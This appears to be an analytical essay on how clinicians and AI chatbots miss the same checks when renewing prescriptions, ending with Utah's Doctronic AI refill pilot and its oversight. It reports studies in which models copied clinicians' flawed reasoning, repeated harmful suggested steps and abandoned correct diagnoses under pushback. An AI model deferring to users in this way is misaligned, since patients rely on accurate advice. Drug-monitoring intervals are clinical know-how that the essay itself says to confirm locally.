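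How much a doctor should trust the model depends on how often it is wrong when the doctor would have been right. This is why accepting every recommendation could improve the plans in the NOHARM study but be dangerous in the trial with planted errors. A doctor with one question and a waiting patient usually has no way to know how often such errors occur.

The formula also excludes the potassium case, because it counts only decisions in which the doctor and the model disagree, and here both omit the test. Reviewing the chatbot's answer more sceptically would not help much, since the doses are correct. The doctor would have to think of potassium independently or see the date of the last result somewhere else.

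## When the clinician and the model miss the same step

A shared omission is a necessary step that both the clinician and the model miss, such as the overdue test in the potassium case. According to *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026), health systems often assume that a second, automated check can only reduce error. But an automated check won't catch the clinician's omission if the model misses the same step.

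Engineers call the problem common-mode failure. In a 1986 experiment that Amoei and colleagues cite, 27 independently developed versions of a program each went through a million tests. Versions failed on the same tests substantially more often than if their failures had been independent. Some inputs are harder than others, so even programs with different designs tend to fail on the same ones.

### The probability that both miss

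Let p be the share of cases in which the clinician misses a necessary check, q the share in which the model does, and m the share in which both do. If the two kinds of miss were independent, m would equal pq. The correlation r between them (not the r in the earlier formula for accepting advice) measures how far the real overlap departs from that:

r = (m − pq) / √(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)).

Rearranging gives the probability of a shared omission:

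m = pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)).

In an invented example, a doctor working alone misses a check in 10% of cases and a chatbot leaves it out in 20%. If the misses are independent, both miss it in 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%, of cases. If the correlation between the misses (r) is 0.5, the figure rises by 0.5 × √(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8), or 6 percentage points, to 8%.

When r is 0.5, the doctor misses the check in 40% of cases where the chatbot omits it, but in only 2.5% of cases where the chatbot mentions it. Most of the chatbot's reminders go to a doctor who would have remembered anyway, so the chatbot reduces missed checks only from 10% to 8%.

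Now suppose the doctor relies on the chatbot and thinks of the check less often, so p rises to 30%. With r still at 0.5, both miss the check in 0.06 + 0.092, or about 15%, of cases, which is worse than the doctor alone. With these values of q and r, a rise in p to about 15% is already enough to cancel the chatbot's benefit.

The calculation so far assumes that the doctor acts on every reminder. If the doctor ignores a share i of the needed reminders, nobody does the check in a share m + i(p − m) of cases. The last column below uses i = 1/2.

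| Invented case | Doctor misses (p) | r | Both miss (m) | Check not done if the doctor ignores half the needed reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 10% | 0 | 2% | 6% |
| Overlapping misses | 10% | 0.5 | 8% | 9% |
| Reliance, independent misses | 30% | 0 | 6% | 18% |
| Reliance, overlapping misses | 30% | 0.5 | 15% | 23% |

Clinicians sometimes ignore good advice. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe an LLM assistant called AI Consult at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Its first version gave feedback when a clinician clicked a button. An internal audit of 100 cases found no unsafe feedback, but clinicians often failed to follow advice that was correct and practical. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, describes a similar problem in a randomised study of 227 radiologists.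 An AI model outperformed 78% of them, but giving them its output didn't improve their average accuracy because they gave it too little weight.

### How much real errors overlap

Nobody knows r, the correlation between clinicians' errors and the model's, for refills. Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital or clinic that has published, for its own cases, how often unaided clinicians and a model err separately and together. Research on diagnosis offers a rough guide. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) gave five models 2,133 written cases that physicians had already diagnosed on an online platform. Individual physicians failed to list the correct diagnosis 49% of the time, and the best model failed 34% of the time. If these failures were independent, both would fail in about 17% of cases. The published percentages imply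 that both failed in about 24%, which makes r roughly 0.3. The same calculation for the weakest model, which failed 54% of the time, gives nearly the same r.

Zöller and colleagues found that when a model missed the diagnosis, an individual physician listed it in 30% to 38% of those cases, and that combined lists were more accurate than those of physicians or models alone. This is good evidence that doctors and models have partly different weaknesses. But the researchers merged the lists with a formula, so no doctor had to notice what a model had left out. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are also now old.

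A model can be more accurate than its users and still miss the same cases. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly diagnosed 36 of 40 cases. Most senior and most intermediate physicians had also missed the other four. After the physicians used the model's help, the number of cases that only the model got right fell from 13 to four, but the number that both the model and the physicians got wrong fell only from four to three.

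Outside medicine, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.41 between people's errors and a model's, and 0.60 between the errors of two models. Changing the prompt does little to reduce such correlations. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) tested 12 combinations of task and prompting strategy, including asking the model to take a contrary view, and the correlation turned negative in only one.

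Even a low correlation between the clinician's errors and the model's matters when errors are rare. In an invented example from Amoei and colleagues, clinicians err in 9.5% of cases and the model errs in 7.5%, so both would err in 0.71% of cases if their errors were independent. They suppose that a clinic finds 1.5% instead, which is a correlation of only about 0.1 but more than doubles the shared errors. With 1,000 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the 1.5% would run from 0.9% to 2.5%, so an ordinary practice would struggle to measure how often its clinicians and the model err together.

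### Why the misses coincide

Sometimes the doctor and the chatbot miss the same check because both lack the same fact. If the date of the last potassium test isn't on the screen where the doctor signs the refill, the doctor is unlikely to type it into the chatbot.

The doctor and the model may also have learned from the same guideline. *Biochemical monitoring after initiation of aldosterone antagonist therapy* (Sinnott, Mansfield and colleagues, 2017) describes the advice at the time from NICE, which writes national guidelines for England. For heart failure, NICE recommended blood tests one week after starting spironolactone or a similar drug, then at one, two, three and six months, and every six months after that. For high blood pressure, it recommended a test within a month and "as required thereafter". A doctor and a chatbot that both followed the high blood pressure advice would have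 no fixed deadline for repeating a test last done 14 months ago. Models that learn from medical text may also pick up the mental shortcuts that mislead doctors, as Amoei and colleagues point out.

When the doctor's question leaves out a step, the chatbot can miss it too. A doctor who asks "Are these usual daily doses?" is assuming that the patient should stay on both drugs, and the chatbot can answer correctly without checking that assumption.

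Models follow a clinician's lead even when instructed not to. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial in which 70 physicians worked on diagnostic cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's opinion first, while the other wrote their own answers and pasted them in with the case. The model's instructions were to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's answers.

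The researchers compared the AI's opinions with physicians' initial answers in 58 cases, half from each group. The AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 3% of cases when it had not seen the physician's answers and in 48% when it had. For next steps, complete overlap rose from 24% to 52%. The researchers planned this comparison only after noticing the pattern in the transcripts, and the sample is small, but the difference for diagnoses is too large to dismiss. Physicians in both groups scored higher with the AI than with conventional resources, so a model that copies some of the doctor's answers can still help.

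Finally, a fluent reply can lead the doctor to stop looking for other checks, which is a form of automation bias. The model's omission then partly causes the doctor's, which raises both p and r. At the extreme, a doctor who checks only what the chatbot mentions will miss every check it omits.

### How clinicians' suggestions change a model's advice

The most detailed evidence on how a clinician's mistakes enter a model's advice comes from Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*. They adapted 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and tested eight models in 21 configurations, which differed mainly in how much reasoning the model did before answering. Each configuration produced a list of possible diagnoses and next steps under three conditions:

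- it saw only the case;
- it also saw an expert's reasoning, including the correct diagnosis;
- it also saw flawed reasoning that lacked the correct diagnosis and proposed poor next steps.

The researchers ran each condition 20 times per case and always told the model to do its own analysis and not mimic the clinician. The poor next steps were ones an inexperienced doctor might plausibly suggest, such as an unnecessary procedure or a delay in needed treatment. After clinicians rated how much harm each step could do, 246 harmful steps remained.

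When the clinician's list lacked the correct diagnosis, the models became less likely to include it in their own lists, by an average of 5.4 percentage points. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's did not change significantly. This effect of flawed reasoning closely resembles a shared omission, but the poor next steps may have caused part of the drop, because the researchers changed the list and the next steps together. Expert reasoning raised the rate by 20.4 points, though some of that gain must have come from copying, since the expert's list contained the answer.

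Models also repeated many of the harmful steps. These are averages across the 21 configurations:

| Worst likely harm from the step | Repeated in at least one of 20 runs | Repeated in more than half the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 23.0% |
| Severe | 41.0% | 9.7% |
| Death | 32.1% | 5.3% |

A doctor usually asks once, so the middle column overstates the risk from a single question. It also includes steps that a model might have proposed without the clinician's input. When Lopez and colleagues subtracted the overlap that occurred without that input, the increase was 34.2 percentage points for GPT-4o but no more than about half a point for Gemini 3 Pro. The choice of model therefore matters a great deal, and the averages describe none of the models well. All of these models have successors.

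The last column shows the effect of majority filtering, which runs the same question many times and keeps only the steps that appear in more than half the answers. It removed most of the harmful steps, including 83.5% of the potentially fatal ones that models had repeated. It also discarded 20.5% of the helpful steps that experts had suggested, while keeping 73.1%.

Majority filtering could make omissions worse. If only eight of 20 answers mention the overdue potassium test, the filter deletes it, and it cannot add a test that no answer mentions. The filter suits settings where the main danger is a harmful recommendation, but with refills the main danger is usually a missed step.

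Lopez and colleagues also had a clinician argue with the models. When GPT-4o had picked the correct diagnosis and the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one, the model switched 97% of the time. GPT-5 with reasoning switched only 6% to 7% of the time, but it also resisted valid corrections. When it was wrong and the clinician was right, it accepted the correction in only about 27% of cases.

### The argument that a doctor reviews every answer

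A common reassurance is that a doctor reviews every answer and will therefore catch any omission. The argument depends on four premises:

1. The doctor reads the answer.
2. The doctor knows what should be there.
3. The doctor has time to look.
4. The doctor acts on what the search finds.

The review catches an omission only if all four conditions hold for it. If each held in 90% (another invented number) of the cases where the earlier ones held, the review would catch 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of omissions.

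The first premise is reasonable for a chatbot, because the doctor typed the question, wants the reply and can often read it in seconds. But a doctor who doesn't already know what is missing can't spot the omission by reading the reply, so the first premise is of little use without the second.

The second premise has some support. Doctors train for years, and the risk of combining spironolactone with a drug like lisinopril is standard knowledge. The UK's medicines regulator issued a safety notice about such combinations in 2016. Doctors also know things about their patients that the chatbot is never told. But they often consult a chatbot because they are unsure, and many of their questions fall outside their specialty. Even a doctor who knows the potassium risk has to think of it while discussing a sore knee. In the data from Zöller and colleagues, when a model missed the diagnosis, individual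 physicians also missed it in 62% to 70% of cases. Those were hard diagnostic cases, so the figure should be lower for a well-known drug risk, but it shows why general competence isn't enough to catch what a model misses.

Finding the date of a potassium test may take only a few seconds in an open record, and a chatbot that answers the dose question quickly could free up those seconds. That argument is fair for one check the doctor already has in mind, but searching for anything the answer might have left out takes longer. Physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues spent an average of more than ten minutes per case, with no patient waiting. Their cases were much harder than a refill, but few doctors could spend even a fraction of that time on every renewal.

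The search also has to happen early enough for the clinician to use the result. When Penda's staff tested AI Consult, they found that advice arriving as the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory came too late to be much use. The clinician had often explained the plan by then and felt uncomfortable taking it back.

The fourth premise seems the safest, because few doctors would knowingly ignore a dangerous result. Clinicians at Penda also appear to have learned from a later version of AI Consult, which showed a red alert for serious problems. The share of visits that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the study.

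However, Sinnott and colleagues found that a high potassium result doesn't always lead to action. They studied UK patients who were already taking lisinopril or a related drug and then started spironolactone or a similar one. Guidelines recommended stopping the new drug if potassium reached 6 mmol/L. The first blood test within two months showed that level or higher in 128 patients, but only 68 (53%) stopped the drug within 30 days of the test. Some of the others may have had a lower dose or a normal repeat test, which the study did not count as stopping. Still, 53% is far too low to take the fourth premise for granted.

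The second premise is the weakest for refills, because the other three can all hold while the doctor never thinks of potassium.

### Doctors without AI also omit checks

Supporters of chatbots can point to strong evidence that doctors also miss these checks when they work without AI. Sinnott and colleagues followed 10,546 patients, nearly all of whom started spironolactone between 2004 and 2014. Only 31.2% had a blood test on record within two weeks, and 63.5% had one within two months. Patients whose potassium was already high were no more likely to have the early test. Doctors usually tested eventually, and 94.9% of patients had had at least one test by the end of a year.

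Hospital tests missing from the practices' records don't seem to explain the low early figure. The figure was almost the same, at 32.7%, among patients who had not been in hospital around the time they started the drug.

Blood tests are also often missed when patients start painkillers. *Laboratory Monitoring of Patients Treated with Antihypertensive Drugs* looked at people who started a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug, the class that includes ibuprofen. Among those whose blood pressure drugs put them at risk of an interaction, only 10.7% had both potassium and kidney function tested within three weeks.

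Missed potassium checks probably harm patients. *Management of hyperkalemia during treatment with mineralocorticoid receptor blockers* cites a study of patients with diabetes who took spironolactone or drugs like lisinopril. Patients whose potassium was checked regularly had half the risk of harm related to high potassium, though they may also have received better care in other ways.

The reply is therefore right to compare a doctor using a chatbot with a doctor working without one, rather than with a perfect doctor. By that standard, a chatbot that omits the potassium check half the time could still prevent some omissions. The doctor and the chatbot can't both miss the check more often than the doctor misses it, so the chatbot does no harm as long as the doctor's miss rate, p, doesn't rise and the chatbot's answer doesn't lead the doctor to skip a planned check. But the reply doesn't show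 that p stays the same, and the experiments on automation bias give good reason to expect it to rise, at least for some doctors and some tasks.

The best evidence that AI can reduce omissions in practice comes from a study of the later version of AI Consult. Korom and colleagues compared clinicians with and without the software across 39,849 visits. Independent physicians who reviewed the notes found 10% fewer errors in ordering tests and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. Missing investigations were among the problems that became less common. Some caution is warranted because staff from Penda and OpenAI wrote the study.

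That result doesn't transfer easily to a chatbot that answers questions. AI Consult read the visit notes in the background and could flag a problem the clinician hadn't thought to ask about, though it still depended on what the clinician had typed into the record. Its designers had also specified which gaps, such as missing vital signs, should trigger a red alert.

Better decisions also may not show up quickly in patients' health. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a randomised trial with 9,691 patients at 16 Kenyan clinics. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that the software improved decisions but did not significantly change patients' short-term outcomes. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which is too short to reveal much about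 the effects of a blood test missed at a yearly renewal.

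## What must be checked before a refill

A prescriber who signs a refill is making a new decision to treat the patient, even if someone else chose the drug years ago. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on regulating doctors, warned that patients who keep refilling a drug without reassessment "may remain on outdated or suboptimal therapy for months or years". The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, said in June that a refill request can be a chance to notice a worsening illness or a complication of the drug.

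### Six questions

Before signing, the prescriber needs answers to six questions:

1. Does the patient still need the drug?
2. Is this the current drug and dose?
3. What has changed since the last prescription?
4. Is the patient taking the drug as prescribed, and is it working?
5. Are the necessary tests and measurements recent enough, and are the results acceptable?
6. When will somebody next review the treatment?

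Doctors can easily overlook whether a patient still needs a drug, because long-term prescriptions tend to continue by default. A drug prescribed to protect the stomach during a course of painkillers can stay on the list for years after the painkillers stop. The reason for a drug also affects the other checks. The doctor in the potassium case had not started the spironolactone and assumed it was for blood pressure. If a cardiologist prescribed it for heart failure, the patient needs blood tests on a fixed schedule and may get worse without the drug.

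A patient's current dose may not be the usual dose. Suppose the cardiologist halved the spironolactone last month after a high potassium result. The chatbot would still be right that 25 mg is a usual dose, but a doctor who prescribed it would put the patient back on the dose that raised the potassium. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) similarly warns that a hospital or specialist may have stopped or adjusted a drug while the old prescription still looks active in pharmacy data.

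Changes worth asking about include new diagnoses, pregnancy, other drugs and allergies. Lisinopril can harm a fetus, so a routine refill becomes dangerous if the patient is pregnant. The Office gives the example of a patient on a common type of antidepressant who has since been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, which may call for different treatment. Some changes are never recorded. For example, a week of vomiting can temporarily reduce kidney function, and only the patient may know that they were ill.

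Supply dates give a rough idea of whether the patient takes the drug. Someone who collected 90 once-daily tablets 150 days ago, with none left over from before, can have taken at most 60% of the doses. If that patient's blood pressure is high, the reason may be missed tablets rather than too low a dose. Raising the dose could cause dizziness or a fall once the patient starts taking every tablet.

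Either the date or the value of a test result can be a reason not to sign a refill. A potassium level of 5.8 mmol/L from last week, for example, is recent but too high. Earlier results also help, because readings of 4.4, 4.8 and 5.2 over two years might each raise no concern alone but together suggest that something is changing.

The length of the supply affects when somebody will next ask these questions. A patient with a year's supply has no reason to contact the practice for a year, unless the doctor also books a test or a visit.

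### Tests for eight common treatments

The intervals in the table are for adults on a stable dose. Those for metformin, levothyroxine and warfarin come from US drug labels. The others come from NICE in England (spironolactone and lithium), the British Society for Rheumatology (methotrexate), the UK's Faculty of Sexual and Reproductive Healthcare (contraceptives) and the European Heart Rhythm Association (apixaban). Illness, a new dose or an interacting drug can make an earlier test necessary. Guidance changes over time and differs between countries, so a prescriber should confirm the interval in current local guidance.

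| Treatment | What to check | Usual interval | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE inhibitor, such as lisinopril, with spironolactone | Potassium and kidney function | 6 months in heart failure; less clearly fixed for high blood pressure | High potassium, which can disturb the heart's rhythm |
| Metformin | Kidney function | At least yearly | Lactic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood |
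| Levothyroxine | Thyroid-stimulating hormone | 6 to 12 months | Irregular heartbeat and bone loss if the dose is too high |
| Lithium | Lithium level; kidney function, thyroid function and calcium | Level every 3 months in the first year, then every 6 months for most people; the rest every 6 months | Lithium poisoning and kidney damage |
| Warfarin | INR, a measure of how slowly the blood clots | 1 to 4 weeks | Bleeding if the INR is too high, clots if it is too low |
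| Apixaban | Kidney function, blood count and weight | At least yearly, more often in frail or older people | Bleeding, or a stroke if the dose is too low |
| Methotrexate for arthritis | Blood count, liver and kidney function | At least every 12 weeks | Bone marrow failure and liver damage |
| Combined contraceptives | Blood pressure, weight, migraine and smoking | Yearly | Blood clots and stroke |

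No single cut-off works for every drug. Requiring blood tests within the past year would be reasonable for metformin, but it would let a patient on methotrexate go nine months too long without testing.

A recent test can still rule out a refill. According to its US label, doctors should not use metformin when the estimated filtration rate, a measure of kidney function, is below 30, and should reconsider it if the rate falls below 45. For methotrexate, the instructions on the prescription need as much attention as the blood tests, because patients with arthritis take it once a week and taking it daily by mistake can be fatal.

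A refill can become wrong without any new test result. For atrial fibrillation, the recommended apixaban dose on the US label drops from 5 mg to 2.5 mg twice a day if the patient meets at least two of three conditions: age 80 or over, weight 60 kg or less, and creatinine 1.5 mg/dL or more. (Creatinine rises as kidney function falls.) A 79-year-old woman who weighs 58 kg and has a creatinine of 1.1 meets only the weight condition, so 5 mg is correct. On her 80th birthday she meets two, and her usual refill is now twice the recommended dose. If her doctor asks a chatbot only whether 5 mg twice a day is a usual dose, the correct answer is still yes, because the question leaves out her age and weight.

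### How often ordinary practice misses the checks

The late potassium tests that Sinnott and colleagues found are part of a wider problem. For *The prevalence and nature of prescribing and monitoring errors in English general practice* (2013), Avery, Ghaleb and colleagues reviewed 6,048 prescription items for 1,777 patients at 15 practices. They found a prescribing or monitoring error in about one item in 20, affecting one patient in eight. Most were mild or moderate, but about one item in 550 had a severe error.

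Many of those items needed no monitoring, so the overall rate understates how often doctors miss tests that are due. Stocks, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2015), in *Examining variations in prescribing safety in UK general practice*, searched the records of 526 practices. Of 182,721 patients whose drugs required monitoring, 11.8% had missed at least one of the tests the researchers looked for. For individual tests, the share ranged from 10.4% to 41.9%. Of the patients at risk of a potentially hazardous prescription, 5.3% had received one.

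Audits like these often use lenient limits. PINCER, an English trial of a pharmacist-led method for reducing medication errors, measured missed kidney and potassium tests. It counted only patients aged 75 or over who took an ACE inhibitor or a loop diuretic (a strong water tablet) and had gone 15 months without a test. The 71-year-old in the potassium case, last tested 14 months ago, would have met neither the age limit nor the time limit.

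On the other hand, a test missing from a practice's records may have been done in a hospital, and most overdue tests would probably have been normal. The figures are also more than ten years old, come from the UK and don't separate refills from new prescriptions. They give only a rough idea of what an AI system has to beat.

### The harm of refusing

Refusing a refill until every answer is complete can hurt patients too. The American College of Physicians warned that wrongly continuing or wrongly interrupting treatment can cause serious harm. Apixaban's US label carries a prominent warning that stopping it early raises the risk of blood clots and strokes. Suddenly stopping some beta blockers, a group of heart drugs, can cause chest pain or a heart attack. Missing a few days of levothyroxine usually matters much less, because the drug stays in the body for weeks.

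The doctor often has an option between approving a year's supply and refusing the refill. In the potassium case, the doctor could order a blood test for the next day or two, prescribe a short supply, and decide about the rest when the result arrives. This works only if somebody looks at the result. It may also be impractical for a patient who lives far from a laboratory or can't afford the test.

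Supporters of automated refills argue that interrupted treatment is the larger problem. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cites estimates that not taking drugs as prescribed kills 125,000 Americans each year and leads to $100 billion to $300 billion in avoidable care. Those figures cover every reason for missing doses, including side effects and forgetting, and easier refills would solve only some of them. Matt Pavelle, co-founder of the AI company Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem came from friction in getting a prescription, but he included cost in that, and faster AI approval doesn't help patients who can't afford their drugs.

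Still, access to primary care is a problem in Utah. The Office cites an estimate that 22.1% of adults there had no primary care provider in 2023. Without an automated refill, some of them may get no refill at all, rather than a careful review by a doctor who knows them.

### How Doctronic handles a renewal

In Utah, Doctronic's AI now does the work of a renewal, though a physician still approves the result. The state and the company signed the terms in October 2025, and the service opened to patients in January 2026. Utah agreed not to enforce certain licensing and telehealth rules while the company follows an agreed procedure. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), a renewal works like this:

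1. The patient opens a free account, proves their identity through an outside service and photographs the pill bottle or an old prescription label.
2. The software reads the drug and dose from the photograph and checks that the name matches the patient.
3. It asks Surescripts, the prescription network, for the patient's latest prescription. If that shows a different dose or schedule, a clinician licensed in Utah takes over.
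4. The AI asks the patient what the drug is for, how well it works, and about side effects, symptoms, allergies, other drugs and supplements, recent illness and any blood tests the drug requires.
5. It then either recommends a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician.

The AI is not allowed to start a drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. The pharmacist can see that a renewal came from an AI and can send it to one of Doctronic's physicians. Patients can also ask for a physician at any point, and after a limited number of renewals they must see a clinician in person or by telehealth.

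As described, this covers more of the six questions than many ordinary renewals do. The doctor in the potassium case asked one question about doses and renewed the prescription for a year. Doctronic's AI would ask the same patient about painkillers and blood tests, and could approve at most a 90-day supply. If it approved that supply without a new test, the potassium result would be 17 months old at the next renewal, compared with 26 months under the doctor's one-year renewal.

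The weak point is that an AI without access to the patient's medical record has to rely on the patient's memory when it asks about blood tests. A patient who says "yes, I had my bloods done" may be thinking of a cholesterol test, or of a potassium test from 14 months ago.

### What the dispensing record lacks

The Surescripts query returns a dispensing record, which lists the drugs that pharmacies have supplied. In its policy memorandum of May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy compared this with a full health record. Set against the six questions, the gaps are large:

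| Question | What the dispensing record offers | What only a fuller record can add |
|---|---|---|
| Still needed? | The drug's name | The diagnosis, and whether a specialist has stopped the drug |
| Current dose? | The strength and amount last supplied | A change made at a recent visit or hospital stay |
| What has changed? | Other drugs from pharmacies | New diagnoses, pregnancy and reactions to drugs |
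| Taken as prescribed? | The dates of each supply | A clinician's notes about missed doses |
| Tests acceptable? | Nothing | Laboratory results, blood pressure and heart rate |
| Next review? | Nothing | The monitoring a clinician has planned |

The Office defended the pilot partly by pointing to other prescribers who also work with little information, such as emergency doctors and pharmacists who supply emergency refills. It conceded that the comparison is incomplete, because an emergency doctor can examine the patient and a local pharmacist may remember them. It also accepted that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic's patients have.

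Even so, it decided against requiring access to the health record, because that would exclude people who have no regular doctor or whose doctor's records Doctronic can't reach. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients, on their first or second visit, to share their record or take a free telehealth appointment. If a patient declines, Doctronic must ask why and keep the answer.

One of the Office's main arguments for this softer rule was that the drug list already leaves out "drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring". But the list in the signed agreement includes lisinopril, spironolactone, metformin and levothyroxine, which all need regular blood tests. It also includes apixaban and several combined contraceptives. Of the treatments in the earlier table, only lithium, warfarin and methotrexate are missing from the list. The memorandum itself gives kidney tests for metformin as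 an example of what a full record would add.

The potassium case could therefore happen in Utah. The 71-year-old could ask Doctronic to renew both blood pressure tablets and a prescription for ibuprofen, which is also on the list. The AI might well stop the request. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that it checks for interactions at every renewal, and the agreement requires it to ask about blood tests. But the drug list doesn't provide the protection the Office claims.

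### The safeguards proposed in May

Members of Utah's pharmacy and medical boards had publicly questioned several drugs on the list. They were worried about drugs for irregular heart rhythms, bleeding from anticoagulants and similar drugs, and the risks of steroids and diuretics when records are incomplete. After consulting clinical experts, the Office proposed the following rules:

| Drug | Proposed rule |
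|---|---|
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel | Before every refill, ask about bleeding, signs of bleeding in the brain, new interacting drugs and surgical or other invasive procedures, and send any "yes" to a physician. Start with a 30-day supply. Require a physician visit with a kidney test at about day 90, a physician's review twice a year after that, and current laboratory results on file. |
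| Prednisone and methylprednisolone | Never automatically renew a short course that tapers off. For long-term prednisone, require a physician visit at day 60 and then every three months, with attention to blood sugar, bone density and the adrenal glands. |
| Chlorthalidone | Require a basic metabolic panel within 30 days of the first refill, and a physician visit at day 90 to recheck blood salts and blood pressure. |
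| Flecainide | Remove it from the list. |

These rules are much stricter than the general procedure. For apixaban, the AI can't accept a patient's word that the blood tests are fine, because current results have to be on file. The rule for steroids addresses a different danger, which is renewing a short course that is supposed to end. Even perfect test results wouldn't justify that renewal.

Oddly, the memorandum proposes a blood test for chlorthalidone but has no equivalent rule for spironolactone. Chlorthalidone tends to lower potassium, while spironolactone raises it, especially when taken with lisinopril. The Office was responding to the drugs that board members had named in public comments, which may explain the gap, but patients taking spironolactone still face this risk.

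The Office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which disclaimed liability for malpractice and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Office wanted the malpractice disclaimer removed and the limit lifted for claims about renewals in the pilot.

### Physician review and the board's objections

According to the agreement, a physician checks every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends renewals directly to the pharmacy, and physicians review all of them afterwards. After that, physicians review a sample of 5% to 10% each month.

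The company has described the phases differently. Fortune (2026) reported that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication, then a random 10%. The drug list has nine classes, so if "category" means class, doctors would check 2,250 renewals in advance instead of those for 250 patients. Fierce Healthcare reported a 10% check in the second phase, but the agreement requires a review of every case. These differences determine how many mistakes a physician could catch before the patient takes the drug.

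The Utah Medical Licensing Board learned of the programme only after it had started. In its letter of 20 April, the board asked the state to suspend the programme immediately and argued that every refill needs a clinical decision about doses, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works.

The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). It noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter and complained that the board should have acted in a public meeting. The department refused to suspend the pilot because a licensed physician was reviewing every refill and several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. It also invited the board to study the results and help assess future proposals.

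The reply addresses the danger in the first phase better than the danger in later ones. If a physician approves each renewal, the AI alone can't send an unsafe one to the pharmacy. But the pilot is meant to test whether that approval can be dropped, and the board objected to refills without individual clinical judgment. Officials said the company must show consistent safety before the next phase. The agreement lists what to measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no minimum score.

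### The first five months

In May the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the recommendations to renew. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results. A second physician then reviewed the disputed cases. In 97% of all recommended renewals, at least one physician considered renewal appropriate.

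For every 1,000 requests, those percentages work out roughly as follows:

| AI's decision | Physicians' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agreed | 655 |
| Renew | First physician wanted more information, second agreed with the AI | 43 |
| Renew | Neither physician agreed with the AI | 22 |
| Escalate | Physician agreed | 193 |
| Escalate | Physician thought it too cautious | 87 |

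If the AI had acted alone, about 65 renewals in every 1,000 requests would have reached the pharmacy without information that a reviewing physician wanted. That physician wasn't always right to want it, and the second physician usually thought the renewal could go ahead. Still, the result is encouraging for human review, because at least some physicians noticed a missing test despite seeing a recommendation to approve.

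The 97% is a generous measure, because the second physician saw only the cases in which the first had hesitated. A second opinion could therefore raise the approval rate but never lower it. Suppose the second physician had also reviewed the 655 approved renewals and wanted more information for 9% of them. Another 59 renewals would have been in dispute. (The 9% is borrowed from the first reviewers, and the real figure could be higher or lower.)

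The AI and the physicians could also agree on an unsafe renewal, because the physicians judged each one on the information that the AI had gathered. If the AI never learned that a patient takes ibuprofen, the physician wouldn't know either, and their agreement would count as a success. The American College of Physicians argued in June that agreement rates can't by themselves show that the system is safe to use alone, and called for independent studies of whether it misses clinically important problems. Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the renewals, so the state's decision to commission an outside evaluation was sensible.

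The number of cases was also small. If an AI made severe errors as often as the English practices did, at one in 550 items, reviewers checking 250 renewals would find no severe error about 63% of the time. Finding none in 250 would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 1.2%, or one in 83, which is more than six times the English rate. The second phase, planned for 1,000 patients, would give a much better estimate, but physicians would find errors after the prescriptions had gone out.

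The AI's caution makes some patients wait for a physician unnecessarily. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more requests. But TechTarget lists the need for new laboratory work among the reasons for escalation. A system that escalates less often might also approve more refills for patients whose tests are overdue, unless the company can separate those cases from the rest. The state said it welcomed overcaution in a new system and wasn't rushing to reduce it.

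The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that, after about three months, the state had no robust evidence that patients benefited, though it had heard favourable comments about round-the-clock access and service in several languages. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. The company rated the risk as minor to moderate at most in the disagreements it had analysed. Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system found vulnerabilities, but the Office judged that safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

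### The pilot in late 2026

Doctronic was still in the first phase after seven months, according to Fierce Healthcare. By then the state and the medical board had set up a joint working group. Utah officials reported in *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the board, that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, and that the disagreements generally carried mild risk. Officials had also started the independent evaluation, strengthened the requirements for access to records and removed one drug from the list. The slides don't name the drug, but it was probably flecainide, the only one the Office had said to remove.

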